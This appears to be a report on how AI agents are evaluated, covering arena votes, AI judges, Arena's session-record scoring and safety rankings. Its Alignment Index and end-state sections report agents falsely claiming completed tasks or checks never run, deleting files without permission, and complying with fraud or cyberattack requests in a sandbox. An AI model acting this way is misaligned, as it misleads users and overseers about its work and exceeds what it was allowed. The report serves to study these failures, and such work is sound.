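About a third of the votes in Computer Agent Arena were ties, which give little information about which agent was better. Wang and colleagues tested how mistaken votes would affect the ranking by randomly changing some of the votes. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.87 with 10 percent of votes changed and 0.61 with 30 percent changed. If the rankings included all 12 agents, about 4 of the 66 pairs of agents switched order in the first case and about 13 in the second.

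The length of a run also affects the ranking. Wang and colleagues stopped all agents after 50 steps. When they cut 100 pairs of runs to 15 steps and collected new votes, the new ranking correlated at only 0.71 with the original. The 50-step limit may likewise disadvantage agents that start slowly but finish long tasks well.

Each battle cost about $1.24, of which 72 cents went to the model provider, 50 cents to the annotator and 2 cents to the virtual machines. Narrowing every rating to ±10 points would take about 4,600 battles per agent, or some 28,000 in total for 12 agents, since each battle involves two. At these prices, that would cost roughly $34,000. A large company could easily afford this, but the agents would soon be out of date and the work would have to be repeated.

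### AI judges of agent runs

An AI judge would be cheaper than human voters, but in BrowserArena two AI judges matched the original votes less reliably than the new annotators did. One of them did better without the animation than with it, even though the animation shows problems that an agent's own account can leave out. With so few tasks, the difference may be chance, or the model may have been unable to interpret so many images.

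Later judges handle screenshots more selectively. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge called the Universal Verifier. It writes criteria before it looks at the run, then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It scores the process separately from the outcome, so an agent that did everything right until a login page stopped it gets credit for the process but not for completing the task. A further pass checks for side effects, such as an unrequested item in the shopping cart.

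The Universal Verifier agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. It wrongly accepted 1 to 8 percent of failed runs, compared with at least 22 percent for WebJudge and at least 45 percent for WebVoyager's judge, both of which are older. Rosset and colleagues credit the design for the improvement, but their judge also ran on a newer model, GPT-5.2, while the earlier judges used o4-mini and GPT-4o.

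Other results from 2026 are less favorable to AI judges. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a language model reached the same verdict as human annotators on 95 of 120 runs, while a program that inspected the state of the software matched them on 113. The model did worst on runs that used the command line heavily, because the screenshots showed only part of the text. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two AI models labeled 150 runs, for example by whether the agent or the benchmark was to blame for a recorded failure. The models disagreed on 74. Assigning blame is harder than picking the better of two runs, so this rate doesn't apply directly to votes, but it suggests that a single AI judge is a poor replacement for voters when the cause of a failure is unclear.

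### Successors in 2026

CoArena, which Kovuru and Jannu described in September 2026, is the closest successor to these platforms. Users submit real desktop or browser tasks, two agents attempt them in identical environments, and judges compare recordings and results without knowing which agent produced them. A team of several models can also enter as a single agent.

CoArena sends a random share of battles to three judges instead of one, and an agent wins those only if at least two judges vote for it. It also gives less weight to judges who habitually favor one side of the screen or vote faster than they could have read the results. These rules should catch careless voting, but not errors that a careful judge would miss.

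Kovuru and Jannu use votes and ratings only as illustrations and report no measured results. They acknowledge that a young platform gets most of its judgments from a few people and that many battles have only one judge, the user who submitted the task. A ranking based on a few such users reflects their habits. According to Y Combinator's company profile *Coasty*, the company behind CoArena also develops its own computer-use agent, so outside checks of the ranking would be valuable. The OECD's catalogue entry *Coarena*, which the organization has not vetted, lists 57 measures that supplement the votes, including speed, cost and recovery from errors.

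*DSArena* (2026) extends blind votes to agents that analyze data and deliver a finished report. It combines voters' stated reasons with measured features of the run and the report, which could help explain why people prefer one analysis to another. Arena's Agent Arena ranks agents from records of their sessions instead of pairwise votes.

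## Measuring actions from session records and end results

In Arena's Agent Mode, a user gives a model a job, such as building a website or analyzing a spreadsheet, and the model works through it with tools. When Arena began ranking these agents on 4 June 2026, it dropped the pairwise vote. Each user works with one agent, and Arena scores that agent from the record of the session.

Arena says people now use agents for such varied and complex tasks that evaluations have to grow along with that use. It also wants to separate the contributions of an agent's parts, because a vote for a finished program doesn't show whether its success came from the main model, a second model that made the images, or the harness.

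Battles would also be impractical for long jobs. In a chat battle, the user can send the same follow-up question to both models. But once two agents have written different programs, the user may have to report a broken button to one and a missing page to the other, and would then be supervising two jobs. Battles would also be expensive. According to Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, a typical coding task with Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting costs $33.11 and takes an hour. Two such runs would cost about $66, while a battle in Computer Agent Arena cost $1.24.

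### How a session becomes a score

Arena's method, which it calls causal tracing, randomly assigns the model that directs the agent, then reads the outcome from the session record. If users picked the model themselves, those with the hardest jobs might choose the strongest models and lower those models' success rates. Random assignment gives every model a similar mix of users and jobs, so a lasting difference in average outcomes is evidence of a difference between models.

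When only the main model varies, as in the current rankings, the score on one signal can be written as

average_m = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, over the sessions i that used model m

score_m = average_m − Σⱼ qⱼ × average_j

Here yᵢ is the outcome of a session, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure, and wᵢ is its weight, which is higher for more recent sessions. The last term is the average outcome of a baseline mix in which model j has share qⱼ. Arena usually gives all models equal shares.

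Suppose three models have the following results, with equal weights for all tasks. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Tasks | Successes | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 60% | +10 points |
| B | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| C | 400 | 160 | 40% | −10 points |

The baseline is the plain average of 60, 50 and 40 percent. Pooling all 700 tasks would lower it to 46 percent because C, the weakest model, handled most of them, and A's score would rise to +14 for that reason alone.

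Suppose half of A's tasks are old and count half as much. If A succeeded on 35 of its 50 recent tasks and 25 of its 50 older ones, its average becomes (35 + 12.5) / (50 + 25), or 63 percent. The baseline rises slightly too, and A's score goes up to about +12.

A score also depends on which other models are being compared, so scores from different months are a poor measure of progress. If a fourth model with a 70 percent success rate joined the original three, the baseline would rise to 55 percent and A would drop from +10 to +5 without having changed. This may have happened to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. It had +3.74 percent on Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, a board from the autumn of 2026, but +1.05 percent in the week of 16 to 22 November, after several strong models had joined, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

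The method's great advantage is the amount of data it provides. By 13 August, Arena (2026) had 1,793,983 sessions for 49 models, or about 37,000 per model. Computer Agent Arena, by comparison, kept 2,201 votes in all.

### Five signals, three of them from the user

At launch, Arena read five outcomes from each record. Two of the revisions below concern Bash, a program that runs typed commands.

| Signal | How Arena scored it in June 2026 |
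|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task |
| Praise vs. complaint | Success if explicit praise outnumbers explicit complaints |
| Steerability | After a correction, success if the user accepts the fix, and failure if the user rejects it or gives up |
| Bash recovery | The number of further commands until one works, after an error by the agent, with a penalty for giving up |
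| Tool hallucination | Failure if the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist |

Arena scored each of the five signals and averaged the scores into a figure called net improvement. A model with a net improvement of 8 percent doesn't necessarily complete 8 percent more tasks, because part of its score may come from tidy commands.

Arena abandoned the vote, but its first three signals still depend on the user's judgment. If an agent falsely reports that it has tested a program, a user who believes the report may click "approve" and thank the agent, and both responses count in the agent's favor. The last two signals come from the software and don't depend on what the user notices, but an agent can recover from every failed command and still produce a spreadsheet with the wrong totals.

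Missing clicks can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each succeed on 60 of 100 tasks, and half of the satisfied users of each click "approve". Half of the first model's dissatisfied users click "disapprove", but only a quarter of the second's do, because it fails so slowly that most have already left. The first model gets 30 approvals and 20 disapprovals, a success rate of 60 percent among sessions with clicks. The second gets 30 and 10, a rate of 75 percent. Random assignment makes the models' sessions comparable overall, but not necessarily the sessions in which users chose to click.

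### Why Arena rewrote its signals

Two of the original signals had this problem because they covered only sessions in which something had gone wrong. Arena revised steerability on 30 September and bash recovery on 12 October.

Steerability had measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Suppose one model makes 20 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 16 of them, while another makes four and fixes two. The first scores 80 percent and the second 50 percent, even though the first model's users have to correct it five times as often and are left with twice as many unfixed mistakes. The second model's mistakes may also come from the hardest tasks, where any model would struggle to recover.

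Arena now evaluates every turn it can judge, so a model gets credit for being right the first time. Repeated corrections count against it more than a single correction that it resolves at once. In the example, the first model was right the first time in 80 percent of turns and the second model in 96 percent, so their order reverses. Arena found that the old score had hidden the fact that the newest models need correcting less often. Its help page still describes steerability as how often a model makes a satisfactory fix after a correction, which is closer to the old definition.

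Bash recovery originally used simple rules to decide which commands had failed. The rules counted some correct tests and empty searches as errors, and they missed errors in piped commands, where a later command in the chain can succeed and hide an earlier failure. A language model now assesses each command's purpose, its result and who caused any error.

The scoring was also flawed. A model that never made an error got no credit, and any successful command after an error counted as a recovery. An agent whose installation failed could get credit for recovering just by listing the files in a folder. The new score, bash reliability, is the number of failures per command, so an agent with two failures in 50 commands has a rate of 4 percent. This is clearly better, though an agent that splits its work into many trivial commands will look more reliable than one that does the same work in a few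 difficult ones.

On 18 November, Arena replaced net improvement with the Agent Arena Index. According to Arena, the index has four signals: task completion (the new name for confirmed success), praise vs. complaint, steerability and bash reliability. It no longer includes tool hallucination. Arena had said in June that it would retire signals that lost their relevance, and tool hallucination may have stopped distinguishing between models. In November, IT之家 listed tool hallucination values below 1 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort and Tencent's Hy4.

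The new index uses points instead of percentages. These are the first four places in the Coding Index, which covers 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions:

| Model | Index | Task completion | Median cost per task | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 | 26 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 | not listed |
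| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1,327 | 1,303 | $4.55 | 13 minutes |

Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points but trails Sonnet 5.5 by 8 points on task completion, so its lead must come from praise, steerability and bash reliability. Fewer corrections and cleaner commands have some value, but a developer who mainly wants finished tasks would pay four times as much for Fable as for Sonnet and apparently get no more of them.

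The costs may not carry over to other software. In September, Arena tested 21 combinations of model and harness on coding and found that the choice of harness could significantly change the cost even when success rates were similar.

### Searches, commands and files, but few clicks

How much we can learn about browser use from all this depends on what agents do in the sessions. In one week around the launch, Arena counted 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. Writing code made up 17.5 percent of the tasks and debugging another 8.9 percent. Research and lookup made up 10.8 percent, planning and brainstorming 10.6 percent, image and video work 10.2 percent, and writing documents 9.1 percent.

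About three quarters of the sessions used at least one tool. Agents ran bash commands in 41.1 percent of sessions and searched the web in 27.1 percent. Over the week they made about 2 million tool calls:

| Tool | Calls in the week | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| Bash commands | 936,000 | 47% |
| Writing files | 550,000 | 28% |
| Web searches | 275,000 | 14% |
| Everything else | roughly 240,000 | 12% |

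Sessions with web searches averaged about eight searches each, so Agent Arena contains a good deal of searching. The tools Arena counts don't include clicking or typing on web pages. Even if everything in the last row were browser actions, they would make up only about an eighth of the calls. An agent could also control a browser through bash commands, but nothing in Arena's description suggests this is common.

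Agent Mode has since gained more ways to act on outside services. According to Arena, agents have been able to push code to GitHub since August, and to take actions in Gmail and Google Calendar, as well as read from them, since October. An agent can now do damage by sending the wrong email. But it uses these services through built-in connections, so it doesn't have to find the right button on a website or notice a box that the site has already ticked. A high rank in Agent Arena is therefore good evidence that a model can search, program and manage files, but weak evidence that it can book the hotel room in Lisbon on the hotel's own site.

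### The Alignment Index

In the first records, Arena noticed a more serious problem that it called bluffing, in which an agent presented incomplete work as finished although it could have pointed out the gap. When a request had several parts, agents usually covered all of them. The typical failure was to leave one incomplete, and bluffing was rarer. None of the five signals measured bluffing directly, and a successful bluff would have raised the user's approval.

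On 8 October, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions on three kinds of failure:

- An unauthorized action is something the user didn't ask for. Arena found agents that deleted files without permission.
- False attribution, as IT之家 explains it, means crediting a statement or fact to the wrong source.
- Deceptive completion is a false claim to have finished the task. Arena also found agents that claimed to have performed checks they had never run.

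These measures cover several of the mistakes that votes on answers miss, such as an unrequested booking or a false report that a payment went through. The session record may contain the error message from the failed payment. Of the measures in these rankings, false attribution comes closest to scoring whether a source supports a claim. Neither of Arena's search rankings scores this.

Arena lists GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers and reports that newer generations do better. According to IT之家, several OpenAI models were near the top of the first version of the board, while Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Claude models rank first to third in the Coding Index, so here too the models that users respond to best are apparently not always the most trustworthy. The comparison is loose because the Coding Index is six weeks newer and covers only coding.

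The sample is large enough to find common failures but not to rank models by how often rare ones occur. The 27 models average about 3,300 sessions each. If a model takes unauthorized actions in 2 percent of its sessions, the margin of error is about half a percentage point, so a model at 1.8 percent would be hard to tell apart from one at 2.2 percent.

The labels also require judgment. If a user asks an agent to "clean up" a folder, deleting old drafts might be what the user wanted or a serious mistake. An agent that misreads an error message and reports success has made a false statement, but calling it deceptive assumes the agent had the information to know better.

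### Agents that refuse after they have acted

Real sessions contain few dangerous requests, so Arena tests for those separately. On 3 December, it published a preview of an agent safety ranking for 15 open-weight models (凤凰网科技, *Arena首份智能体安全榜*, 2026). From 180,000 real conversations, Arena selected 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Each model received each request five times in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection, and other models judged whether it had helped.

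On average, the models complied in about 15 percent of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6 percent and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in 44.2 percent. Models complied more often in fraud cases (18.9 percent) than in cyberattack cases (11.6 percent).

Models that started by calling a tool complied in 26.9 percent of cases, compared with 2.1 percent when they started by writing a reply. In 29.5 percent of cases, the model took a step toward the task before refusing. A person who read only the final message would have counted these cases as refusals.

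Over five runs, the average compliance rate rose to 28.8 percent, and MiniMax's to 68.3 percent. The increase probably comes from having five chances instead of one, since nobody followed up or argued with the models. 凤凰网科技 instead attributes it to persistence wearing down the models' defenses. If MiniMax had been equally likely to comply with every request, it would have complied at least once with about 95 percent of them (1 − 0.558⁵). Its actual rate is lower because it refuses some requests consistently and complies with others most of the time.

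These rates come from a sandbox without real accounts, where a model may behave differently than it would with real ones. Arena has not yet tested closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini this way.

### Checking what the agent left behind

When an agent books a hotel room, the session record can show that it pressed the payment button, but the hotel's database shows whether the booking exists. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks with agents that could run commands on a computer. In several cases, the agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system contradicted their reports.

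End-state tests don't rely on such reports. WebArena, a benchmark from 2023, has 812 tasks on working copies of sites such as an online shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. Researchers run the copies themselves, so they can reset a site after each attempt and inspect its contents. If the task is a question, the test compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. If the task is to change a site, a program checks the result, for example whether the forum contains the right post in the right section.

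WebChoreArena uses the same sites as WebArena, but its 532 tasks are more tedious: an agent has to remember many details, do calculations or carry information across pages. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about 59 percent of the WebArena tasks and about 45 percent of the WebChoreArena tasks.

OSWorld measures end results on a whole computer. Each of its 369 tasks has a starting state and a script that examines the files and settings afterwards. If the agent had to correct a spreadsheet, the script opens the saved file and checks the cells. In the original 2024 paper, the best model completed about 12 percent of the tasks and people completed about 72 percent. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0 percent in August 2026 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version, so the comparison with people is rough. But agents can now clearly complete most of the tasks.

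Agents are harder to test on live websites because researchers can't inspect or reset the site's database, or have every model repeat a real purchase, such as a plane ticket, many times. Tests such as Online-Mind2Web therefore rely largely on a judge that reviews the agent's actions and screenshots, and such judges sometimes mark failed runs as successful.

A program that checks the end state tests only for what its author anticipated. For the hotel task, it could look for a booking with the right dates and the refundable rate. An agent that booked two rooms and added travel insurance would pass unless the program also checked for those. The program can also fail an agent that solves the task in a valid way the author did not foresee.

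Some tasks have no single correct end state to check. Two good shopping sites, for example, may have no code in common. In November, Arena described a method that has computer-use agents judge an application by operating it, so a button that does nothing counts against the application even if it looks right in a screenshot. Using this judge to improve how applications are generated raised results from 55.4 to 75.5 percent.

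A single success rate also hides how consistent an agent is. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has the same chance p on every attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

If an agent has an 86 percent chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would almost certainly include a success, but all five would succeed only 47 percent of the time. In practice some tasks are easy and others nearly impossible, which narrows the gap between these two rates, but Princeton University still found a substantial gap for every model. The agents tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order. Inconsistent results would be a problem for a company that has an agent make a thousand bookings, but may not bother someone who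 books one room and can check the result.

End-state tests and session records have nearly opposite weaknesses. Agent Arena covers jobs that people really wanted done, including ones that no test author would think of, but often the only evidence that the result was right is the user's word. WebArena and OSWorld can verify the result, but only for a fixed set of tasks, which developers can train for. In October, Arena argued that fixed tests stop working once a model recognizes that it is being tested, as IT之家 reported. Arena sells an alternative to such tests, but its argument is reasonable, since a model would easily recognize an imitation shop with a familiar list of products.

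### Does a good search ranking predict a good agent?

If votes on search answers predicted how well models do agent work, developers could use those plentiful votes to choose a model for it. The table below, compiled for this report, compares three models that have published scores in both rankings. It combines Arena's search leaderboards from February and March 2026 with its first agent ranking, published in June. The February names come from Aigazine, and the March entries are matched by company, price and number of votes.

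| Model | Search, 25 February | Search, 26 March | Agent, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1255±10 | 1254±6 | +8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1203±10 | 1217±6 | +4.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1218±6 | 1214±5 or 1209±5 | −9.2% |

The agent ranking agrees with the February search ranking on two of the three pairs of models, so Kendall's tau is 0.33. By March, Sonnet had moved just ahead of Gemini 3 Flash in the search ranking, which raised tau to 1. Two unrelated rankings of three models would be identical one time in six, so neither value means much.

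The sizes of the gaps are more informative. In March, Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash were so close on search that Sonnet would have won at most 51 percent of their decisive battles, but as agents they were nearly 14 percentage points apart. The two Claude models were clearly separated on search, by 37 points, but only 3.5 percentage points apart as agents.

This may be partly because agent sessions involve so much coding, which a search ranking hardly tests. The search version of Gemini also had Google's own search built in, while all agents in Agent Arena presumably used the same tools. The rankings are more than two months apart, and the models may have run with different settings.

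Newer data show a similar pattern for votes in general. The table shows three of the models that appear with the same settings in both Arena's overall ranking by votes, which isn't limited to search, and its agent ranking, as IT之家 listed them in November:

| Model | Rating from votes | Net improvement as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon (High) | 1513±9 | +18.29% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1503±9 | +27.44% |
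| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max) | 1482±8 | +3.92% |

Voters showed no clear preference between Gemini 4 Neon and Fable 5.2, although Fable was 9 percentage points ahead as an agent. Both models ranked above Kimi on votes and as agents. With so few models, the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a developer could use votes to rule out the weaker candidates and would then have to test the rest on the actual work.
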